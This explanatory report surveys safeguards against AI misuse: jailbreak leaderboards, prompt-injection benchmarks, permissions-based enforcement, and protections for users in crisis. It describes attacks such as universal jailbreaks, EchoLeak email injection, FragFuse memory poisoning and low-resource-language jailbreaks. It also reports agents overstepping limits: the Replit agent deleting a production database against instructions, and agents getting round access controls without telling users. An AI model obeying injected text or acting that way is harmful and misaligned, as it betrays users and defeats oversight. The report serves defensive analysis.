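All of these controls work only while the weights stay on the host's servers. Someone who steals a copy can run the model without classifiers or logs, and the host cannot cut them off by closing an account. RAND, a US research organisation, says such a thief gains a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" the developer's most valuable work. To guard against theft, a developer can keep few copies, let few employees reach them, and limit how much data can leave the servers. Limiting outgoing data is practical because a large model's weights are far larger than ordinary answers, so an attempt to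 copy them should be easy to notice.

### How much effort it takes to break through

Most developers test their safeguards in their own way, which makes the safeguards hard to compare. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, ran the same attacks against the flagship models of four companies in July 2026. They assembled 1,500 attacks, mostly from publicly known techniques. They combined techniques at random for 1,000 of these, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

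The attacks covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The researchers tested every attack on a small set of harmful requests, then tested the successful ones on larger sets. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain. The table also gives the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search. The lower bound for the two strongest models comes from FAR.AI's own summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

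| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The cost estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attack would actually cost. Newer models were not always safer. Expert-guided testing found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in the other domains.

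Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were accurate or would help anyone build a weapon. They compared their automated grader with human judgements and found that it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes. The true number of jailbreaks is therefore probably higher than the table shows. They also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. A result of zero means only that a model withstood this set of attacks. In August, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reported that a universal jailbreak had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

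The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of classifiers, because each company also trains its model differently. Timm and colleagues credit the stronger results to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. Their explanation fits Anthropic's own comparison of classifiers with refusal training, but four models are too few to prove it.

AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, and they have found one in every system they have tested. Between two models released six months apart, the time needed to find one that worked on questions about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. AISI attributes such gains to the effort companies put into safeguards. In a public attack competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

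That effort goes mainly to a few subjects. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, described a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Classifiers built to stop bioweapons may therefore do little to help the tutoring company with questions about drugs or self-harm.

Attackers' methods have improved too. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in May Davies's team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Safeguards that experts can break in six hours will not stop a government or an organised gang, though AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop such an attack. AISI concludes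 that safeguards can delay misuse and reduce its scale but will not prevent all of it.

A developer's controls are also much less useful if attackers can switch to another model. An attacker blocked by Fable 5 can try Grok next, at an estimated cost of $58. Timm and colleagues therefore propose a minimum standard for all frontier models, based on defences that some developers already use. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require this standard when they buy AI services.

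### The order of 12 June

Withdrawing access is the most drastic control a host has, and in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to use it. On 12 June, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own employees. Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). According to Mondaq, the order was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

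Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans. It said in a public statement, quoted by Mint, that it did so "to ensure compliance", and Mondaq notes that the company did not try to separate users by nationality. Separating them would have been difficult because an account key does not show the user's citizenship, and a business customer may have employees from a dozen countries whose requests all arrive through the same software.

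*US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic called the move disproportionate. According to Verdict, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It had reviewed a demonstration, which exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if governments applied this standard to everyone, it would essentially halt new releases across the industry. At least some access had returned by mid-July, when FAR.AI tested Fable 5.

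The episode shows how quickly a host can cut off access to a model when it chooses to or a government orders it to. A stolen or downloaded copy would have kept running. It also shows that when the host cannot tell its users apart, the control affects people it was not aimed at. The order concerned foreign nationals, but American security teams lost Mythos 5 as well. Nobody suspected the tutoring company's pupils of anything, but if the company had built its product on Fable 5, it would have had to find another model over the weekend.

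### Privacy, unequal access and concentrated power

A host can look for patterns of abuse only if it keeps what people write. Anthropic made 30-day data retention compulsory for Fable 5. Under such a rule, a pupil's question about bleach, or something much more personal, would stay for a month on the servers of a company she may never have heard of. Automated classifiers can check a message without storing it, but a host can detect an attacker who spreads a harmful task over several days only from the logs. The host can reduce the intrusion by letting staff read only flagged conversations and deleting the rest on schedule, although the pupil still has to trust it to do so.

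Restricted access is also unfair to people outside the chosen group. Project Glasswing's roughly 200 organisations could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws, while a small hospital with one IT technician could not, even though criminals attack small hospitals too. The best reply is that the hospital benefits indirectly, because it runs the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else. When a large software company fixes a flaw, the hospital gets the fix in its next update. This reply works less well for software that only a few hospitals use, because its makers are unlikely to be in the programme.

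The objection about power is harder to answer. A developer that controls access decides who counts as a legitimate researcher, and it might turn down a competitor or a critic. A government can overrule the developer, as happened in June, and people in other countries have no vote in that decision. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help with individual refusals, but they would not settle when a weakness is serious enough to justify cutting off everyone. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or to compare them across models. The June dispute exposed a similar gap in cybersecurity. The government treated the jailbreak as a threat to national security, Anthropic considered it minor, and they had no common test for deciding how serious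 it was.

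## The case for putting safeguards in the application

A host can identify its customers but seldom learns what they do with a model's answers. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor think most attempts to build safety into a model fail because of this gap. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that, with few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

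The main example in this argument is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may mention only an urgent deadline and an attached document, as a real colleague's email might. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never receives when it writes the email. Making the model refuse to write phishing emails would therefore require making it refuse to write any emails.

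With both disinformation and homework, a request to a model may not show how the output will be used. Someone who wants to mislead people can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading information on social media did 50 times as much to increase vaccine hesitancy as false information. Similarly, a model has no way to determine whether an essay it is asked to write on *Macbeth* is homework.

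They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where attackers use the output. Against phishing, that means email scanners and lists of known malicious web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message. They would still train models to refuse content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They admit that defences at the point of use place a large burden on the rest of society.

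This is a reason to rely less on the model, but not necessarily a reason to rely more on the application builder. The victim's mail provider runs the email scanner, and a phisher who uses a general chatbot has no reason to install one. The case for relying on the builder is that it decides what its product is for and what the model can access. The tutoring company, for instance, knows that nearly every essay request it receives is homework.

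### Phishing emails and weapons knowledge

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agreed with several of these points but rejected the general rule. He argued that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it. Deciding where each measure belongs takes skill, and he considered blanket statements that exclude either option unhelpful. His position gives a different answer from Narayanan and Kapoor's in at least one important case.

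A safeguard in the model would gain little against phishing. The phisher needs nothing unusual from the model, a refusal would inconvenience millions of honest people, and recipients already have a decent defence. But this argument assumes that the model sees only the email. An agent that gathers details about the victim, writes the message and builds the fake login page has most of the context, and refusing the whole job would barely inconvenience honest customers.

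Weapons knowledge is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. They point out that information on creating pathogens is already on the internet, and that a would-be bioterrorist's real difficulties are getting materials, growing cells without killing them, avoiding infection and spreading the result. Most of the bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary synthetic biology. They say a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of not helping.

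But a safeguard can be worth having even if it doesn't guarantee safety, and the data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a developer has options short of refusing all of biology. The trade-off in refusing also differs from the email case. In a footnote on sexual images made without consent, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that refusing to generate any nudes is worthwhile, even though a model can't tell whether the person shown has agreed. Detailed virology seems closer to that case than to email, because few customers need it, one success could kill a great many people, and no defense blocks viruses the way spam filters block emails.

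Bengio and colleagues reported that by late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. *Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what models can do, distinguishes alignment, much of which depends on context and preferences, from capability control, which sets hard limits that should hold even under attack. It recommends building some of those limits into the data and the weights and combining them with guardrails around the finished system, because each kind of protection fails in different ways.

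Verified credentials could also supply the missing context. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes sorting a model's outputs into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and releasing them only to users with matching credentials. That might work for virology, where a laboratory can vouch for its staff, but no credential shows that a marketing email is honest.

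### The builder's tools

The easiest safeguard to add is a system prompt. Anthropic found that safety instructions there helped Claude Opus 5 in both long conversations and single exchanges. However, a prompt only makes the desired behaviour more likely. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, note that small changes in wording can produce very different responses. They also describe how a tutor can begin with well-judged explanations but drift over successive turns into answers that are too advanced or repetitive. A support chatbot might similarly follow its rule about self-harm when a user mentions self-harm outright, but fail to apply it when the signs build up gradually.

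A builder can also run a guard model, a classifier that checks the user's messages, the model's answers or both. Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's Moderation API are ready-made examples that sort text into categories such as self-harm, hate speech and sexual content. They are easy to add, but their categories are general, and neither was designed to detect an AI tutor writing a student's coursework. A framework such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails lets a builder specify permitted topics and conversation flows, and add custom checks.

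Most of these checks look at one message or answer at a time, so they can miss drift over the course of a conversation. Ramnauth and colleagues have a second model follow the whole conversation and block, redo or redirect answers as it goes. They have used it for small talk, for autism therapy at home and for calming pupils in schools. They do not claim that it will always work, because the second model has to estimate what is going on and social norms are hard to turn into rules.

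The remaining tools matter most for agents. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists checks on retrieved material, sandboxes, human approval, logs and least-privilege permissions, which give each tool only the access its task requires. To show why access matters, it cites EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. A specially written email could cause the assistant to expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything, because the assistant both read messages from strangers and had access to private files. The flaw has since been patched, but any builder can recreate the risk by giving an agent both kinds of access.

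Human approval works only if the person sees the actual action. Before the tutor emails a teacher, the company's server should display the recipient and the full text, because a model that has followed a hidden instruction may also write a misleading summary. Logs let the company find out what happened and whether it happened to anyone else, though they don't stop the first bad email.

### Asking a model and setting a permission

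These tools differ in whether a model decides if the rule applies. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, IBM researcher Baracaldo (2026) calls enforcement soft when it relies on a model, because the result is then probabilistic. Hard enforcement uses ordinary code that gives the same result every time, such as a permission check the model cannot override. Guard models and system prompts are both soft. Baracaldo calls writing a rule into a prompt and hoping the model follows it "Pretty Please" enforcement.

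Some rules, such as "Don't flatter the user", have no exact definition, so only a model can judge whether an answer breaks them. Others, such as "Don't delete the database", are exact, and computer security has had reliable ways to enforce them for decades. Baracaldo objects when builders enforce exact rules with a prompt just because a prompt is easier to write.

Her main example is a 2025 incident on the coding platform Replit. An AI agent deleted a production database, the live one that a business runs on, despite clear instructions not to change anything.

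Under soft enforcement, the agent processes the instruction as text, along with the code, the task and any error messages. The instruction makes a deletion less likely, but the agent's login still has permission to delete. If the agent sends a delete command, the database checks the login and runs the command, and nothing checks whether the command violates the instruction.

With hard enforcement, the builder would give the agent a login that can read the live database but write only to a copy. If the agent then made the same mistake and sent the same command, the database would return an error and the business would still have its data. If the user wanted to ban changes for only one week, the builder would have to provide a switch that withdraws write permission, because typing "no changes this week" into the chat doesn't change the agent's permissions in the database.

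An agent can still do harm with the permissions it has. If its job includes clearing out old customer records, its login must allow deletion, so the agent can also delete the wrong records. The builder then needs backups or a person who approves each deletion. An agent with a read-only login can also leak the records it reads.

An agent that encounters an error may also look for a way round it. Baracaldo cites *Agent Meltdowns*, a 2026 study by Jha and colleagues of how agents respond to harmless faults such as a missing file. In 64.7% of the runs with a simulated error, the agent did something dangerous, such as exploring systems without authorisation or getting round access controls, even though nobody was attacking it. In more than half of those cases it never told the user. A "permission denied" message is an error too, so the read-only login protects the database only if the agent can't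 find an administrator's password in a nearby file.

Baracaldo's recommended design intercepts each action before it runs and checks it against rules stored outside the application. IBM publishes tools of this kind, so it has an interest in the advice, but the design comes from ordinary security practice and doesn't depend on IBM's products. Her survey of papers and frameworks doesn't count deployed products, but it suggests that many builders use a weaker method, enforcing exact rules only through prompts. She found this in several published systems and in popular tests of business agents. OpenClaw, a widely known open-source agent, keeps its "hard limits" in a text file that the model reads.

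### How often attacks get through

Guard models have done badly against attacks designed to beat them. *FragFuse*, another study that Baracaldo cites, broke a forbidden instruction into pieces and mixed them with harmless material in an agent's long-term memory. The attack defeated agents protected by prompts as well as three purpose-built guard systems, GuardAgent, AGrail and ShieldAgent, which all used language models to decide what to allow.

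False alarms also add up. Ramnauth and colleagues warn that making a classifier stricter leads to needless refusals, and that stacking many checks slows the product and irritates users. Suppose the tutor runs five checks on every message, each check wrongly stops 1% of harmless messages, and the errors are independent. A pupil who sends 30 harmless messages in an evening goes through 150 checks and has a 78% chance of being stopped at least once. If each check had the 0.05% error rate that Anthropic reached with its newest classifier, the chance would be about 7%. A small company is more likely to be near 78% than 7%.

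Far more data exist on prompt injection. The late-2025 figure from Bengio and colleagues, about half of attacks succeeding within ten attempts, came from developers' reports on models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a slightly later model's results on a test by the security firm Gray Swan, and VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for that model's successor. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the most recent figures, from Anthropic's testing in July 2026.

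| Model and setting | Success in one attempt | Success in repeated attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10; 63% in 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding task | 0% | 0% in 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 (57.1% with added safeguards) | VentureBeat |
| 13 models, public competition | 0.5% to 8.5% | – | Dziemian and colleagues |
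| Claude Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark, newer benchmark | – | 16.5% in 15 | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | – | 20.0% in 15 | Schneier on Security |

The 33.6% and 2.0% in the table come from different benchmarks, so they can't be compared directly. According to TechFeed, Anthropic replaced the earlier benchmark because its models had almost reached the top score, and the new one uses 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. On the new benchmark, attackers broke the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time, so the fall to 2.0% is real progress in one generation. However, Dziemian and colleagues caution that fixed collections of attacks go out of date quickly, and that attackers who adapt have easily beaten defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

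Attackers in the competition could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually lack this help, so they should succeed less often with a single message. But the task was also harder than in most tests, because in nearly all the scenarios the attacker had to hide what had happened. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing message instructs it to mark an email about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the summary looks normal and the user misses the deadline. Every model was vulnerable to some attacks, and the success rate did not drop as the competition went on.

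The same model can be safe in one product and vulnerable in another. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding task, but on a graphical interface an attack usually succeeded within 200 attempts. Added safeguards helped there, but attackers still had a better than even chance of success. Safeguards helped more with Opus 4.8 on coding tasks, where VentureBeat reports that they cut the success rate of single attempts from 7.03% to 2.09%.

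A builder choosing among models may also find that different tests rank them in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time and attacks hidden in content succeeded 3.77% of the time. In the same tests, the two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, did slightly better than Sol on hidden attacks, but both did worse than Sol on the benchmark that Anthropic used.

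The best result so far is for browsers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios with Anthropic's own software. If the true success rate were 1%, there would be more than a 25% chance of seeing no successes in a test of that size, so it is too early to call the problem solved. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

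Even a 0.2% success rate matters at scale. If each malicious email worked as well as a benchmark attack, an attacker who sent 10,000 of them to people with AI assistants could expect about 20 successes. Builders should therefore assume that some injection will eventually work and decide beforehand what it will be able to reach, mostly by setting the assistant's permissions.

### A company with two programmers

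All this is a lot to expect of a small business like the tutoring company, which might have two programmers and nobody who has ever trained a model. It can't see inside the model, let alone find a backdoor there. If most builders are like this, relying mainly on them for safeguards seems to give the hardest job to the people least able to do it.

The objection is right for some jobs. The company can't make a model resist hidden instructions. The gap between 2.0% and 20.0% in the July tests comes from the developers' work, which the company can influence only by choosing a supplier. The company would also struggle to judge a guard model. Ramnauth and colleagues note that a guard model's coverage can be incomplete for subtle harms and for languages other than English, and two programmers are unlikely to find those gaps before a pupil encounters them.

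Permissions are different because a programmer can restrict a database login without knowing anything about machine learning or seeing inside the model. The restriction holds whether a bad command comes from a hidden instruction, an ordinary mistake or a backdoor from pre-training. The company should probably spend the first of its few weeks on permissions.

If an AI tutor can email teachers, the server should fill in the address from the school's records, so that nothing on a web page can change the recipient. The tutor's login should give access only to the current pupil's record. If a pupil then linked to a page with hidden text telling the tutor to send the whole class's marks to a stranger, and the tutor tried to comply, the worst likely result would be a strange email to the pupil's own teacher. But the hidden text could also tell the tutor to give wrong advice about bleach, and restricting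 the tutor's permissions would not prevent that, because its job is to give advice.

Hard enforcement doesn't work for the rule about essays either. If the server cut off every answer at 200 words, a pupil could still get her *Macbeth* essay by asking for one paragraph at a time, and another pupil would lose the end of a long chemistry explanation. The company would do better to let teachers upload their assignments and have a guard model compare each answer with the assigned question. This is the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say a model lacks, and the company is one of the few parties that can supply it. The check would still make mistakes, but they would only annoy a pupil or let an essay through.

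Some of the company's rules will conflict. It has good reason to stop the tutor from emailing anyone except a teacher, but if a pupil writes that she plans to hurt herself, the company may want a message to go to a parent or an emergency contact at once. Baracaldo gives almost this example and considers such conflicts an open problem. Programmers can build either rule quickly, but deciding which one should win, and who should get the message if the parent is part of the problem, requires somebody who knows about children.

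## The case for safeguards fitted to the people a product serves or affects

A company can know what its product is for without knowing who is using it at a given moment. Suppose a man writes to a chatbot that he hasn't slept for two nights, has realised he is invincible, and can now drive around the clock. The chatbot should play along if he is drafting a comic novel, but if he is having a manic episode, a friendly question about his route could encourage him to drive. OpenAI gave nearly the same example in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), and conceded that ChatGPT might miss the danger and subtly reinforce the belief.

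A filter for forbidden content won't catch every bad answer, and the person most at risk may be the least able to notice one. Treating everybody as fragile would not solve the problem, because a chatbot that answered every mention of death with a hotline number would be of little use to a nurse, or to a pupil writing an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*. The product has to respond differently to different people, so it needs some information about them.

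Checking users' ages is an obvious safeguard but not a sufficient one. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the ages of five people whose deaths led to lawsuits against OpenAI: 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. A perfect age check would have identified only the two who were under 18.

### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI published its first estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The company wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and estimated how often the signs appeared in real conversations. Platformer converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. The last column of the table gives the share of acceptable answers on OpenAI's own tests of difficult conversations,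 before and after the company updated GPT-5.

| Possible sign | Weekly users | Messages | People per week | Acceptable answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 77%, then 91% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 27%, then 92% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 50%, then 97% |

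These estimates are rough. With signs this rare, false alarms are unavoidable, and OpenAI warns that small changes in method could move the numbers a lot. The figure for suicidal users counts only explicit signs, not hints. Some people show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added together.

There seems to be no estimate newer than the 2025 data, which NPR (2026) was still using in September. In February 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the 2025 rates had stayed the same, about 1.35 million of those people would have shown signs of suicidal planning.

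An automated grader produced the test scores. Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers, a clear improvement but smaller than the one the automated grader measured. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a good clinician may still think an answer that fits OpenAI's guide is wrong.

### Finding out how old someone is

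Asking for a date of birth is easy and collects little information, but it works only if users answer honestly. A 12-year-old can join the homework tutor for 13- to 17-year-olds by typing an earlier year.

In January 2026, OpenAI added a second check, software that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18 (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the software may use the general topics the person talks about, the times of day they log on, their pattern of use and the age of the account. The estimate can move an account into the teen version even if the user gave an adult's date of birth, and the estimate can change later.

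OpenAI admits that the system is not perfect but gives no error rate there. The best available figure, from a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder, is that the system mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases. According to the same report, about 100 million users a week are under 18, so that error rate would give adult settings to 12 million of them. OpenAI could catch more minors by moving accounts to the teen version on weaker evidence, but it would then misjudge more adults. Adults outnumber minors by roughly eight to one on these figures, so wrongly flagging 5% of adults would move 40 million of them.

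An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a minor keeps the account but has less access to violent or sexual roleplay, among other things. To regain full access, they can verify their age through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. The design is fairly careful, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults resent having to hand over more personal details because ChatGPT got their age wrong. OpenAI called ID checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

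The opposite mistake, wrongly moving a teenager to an adult account, can also disrupt a parent's safeguards. According to OpenAI's help pages, only the teenager can verify their age, and the parent may then have to reconnect the parental controls. A 16-year-old who prefers the adult version has little reason to verify their age quickly.

The tutoring company has an easier option if it sells through schools. The school already knows each pupil's age and can create the accounts, so the company doesn't have to ask for selfies or guess ages.

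### What parents can see

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent who links an account to a teenager's can change some settings but can't read the teenager's conversations. If the system detects signs of serious distress, it can alert the parent. Parents who never link the accounts get no alert, and these may well be the families where nobody is paying much attention to the teenager.

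The evidence on how well these safeguards work is discouraging. One report found that ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents (Chakarian, 2026). Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens extensively, found that it failed in five key areas, and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026).

Giving parents full transcripts would be simpler and would make the alerts less important, but it would also expose a girl who asks whether what happens to her at home is normal. Teenagers who expect their parents to read everything can move to another chatbot, perhaps one with no protections.

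### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him detailed instructions.

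According to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but the conversations continued. Orlins reports these counts in *Objection*, a commentary that strongly favors the family. The family also alleges that OpenAI had technology to block users who asked for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

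OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer, it blamed his "misuse" of the product and pointed out that its terms forbid asking for advice on self-harm (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). The company argued that he had suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT, and that he told the chatbot people close to him had ignored his calls for help. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards by claiming to be creating a fictional character. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

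The two sides' figures are compatible. If ChatGPT did give the user crisis resources 100 times, it often detected the risk, but it seems to have had no stronger response available when the first referral didn't work. With 377 flags on the account, a person should have reviewed it.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Its example was a chatbot that correctly suggests a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages gives an answer its safeguards should have prevented. This likely happens because the model takes the whole conversation as input, so after hundreds of messages the tone and assumptions built up with the user can outweigh behavior the model learned mostly from shorter examples. OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers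 sometimes let harmful answers through because they rated the content as less serious than it was.

The case is still at an early stage, and the question of fault remains open. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge combined it with other California suits, twelve in all, and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

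More cases are likely to join. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four filed in October, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents allege that ChatGPT knew his age, that at about 2:10 one morning in March he asked it about ending his life, and that it alerted nobody in the 23 days before he died. No court has tested these claims either. He too had earlier used ChatGPT for homework, so the tutoring company can't assume that such conversations happen only on companion apps.

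### Getting another person involved

OpenAI has since worked on the failures in long conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to connect a request with earlier signs of distress. A separate model writes short notes, called "safety summaries", about serious risks in past conversations, and ChatGPT can consult them for a limited time. If someone talks about suicide on Monday and asks a seemingly innocent question in a new chat on Tuesday, ChatGPT is then less likely to answer without taking Monday's conversation into account.

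OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the warning signs were spread across several conversations. It doesn't give the starting rates, so if the first figure is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which would leave two in five answers unsafe, or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also ran the tests itself, on conversations it had designed to be difficult.

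Even when a chatbot gives a better answer, the person is still alone with it. In May 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, which lets an adult name one friend, relative or carer in advance. According to *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026), automated systems look for conversations that suggest a serious risk of self-harm, trained reviewers assess them, and OpenAI may then notify the contact. This adds the stronger response that the referrals in the Raine case lacked, and the human review should mean fewer families are frightened by false alarms.

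The feature does nothing for anyone who hasn't set it up, and few people may know it exists. When NPR's reporters looked for it in September, a new user completed sign-up without seeing it mentioned. When she asked ChatGPT's voice version about it, it suggested that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature wasn't yet available by voice and that adoption was "good", but gave no numbers. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher, told NPR that ideally the company would offer it to all users before they were in an emergency.

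### Reminders, disclosures and report buttons

Several cheaper measures rely on the user to act. A break reminder, for example, appears after a long session, and the user can dismiss it with a tap. It may help someone who has lost track of time, but it won't appear for someone whose worst conversation lasts ten minutes, and it may feel like a rejection to someone with nobody else to talk to.

Disclosure, which means telling people that they are talking to a machine, prevents outright deception and matters for a small child or a confused elderly person. But many people who become attached to an AI already know what it is. In one of OpenAI's training examples, a user says he likes talking to AI more than to real people, so telling him that it is an AI would add nothing. OpenAI recommends an answer that is friendly about the compliment and encourages him to keep up with other people.

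A report button can reveal problems that testing missed, but only if users recognise that something is wrong and somebody reads their reports. A pupil who has come to rely on flattering answers will not report them, so the tutoring company also needs a way for parents and teachers to complain.

### The teddy bear

Age prediction, parental controls and Trusted Contact are ChatGPT features, and companies that build on OpenAI's models don't automatically get them. The tutoring company or a toymaker would have to build its own versions.

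For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, published in November 2025, researchers at the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, held long conversations with toys that contained chatbots. The worst was Kumma, a FoloToy teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Kumma told the testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual fetishes in detail. Its safeguards weakened as the conversations went on, much as OpenAI had said ChatGPT's could.

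OpenAI quickly suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, but only after outsiders had bought the company's teddy bear and talked to it. FoloToy took the bear off sale for a safety review and was selling it again before the end of the month. GPT-4o's answers about fetishes might have been acceptable for an adult who asked. OpenAI couldn't see that its model was running in a teddy bear. FoloToy could, but it had not done enough to restrict what the bear said.

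### Weaker protection in other languages

A safeguard that works in English may fail for people who speak another language. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. They got harmful answers to 79% of the requests in at least one of these languages, compared with less than 1% in English.

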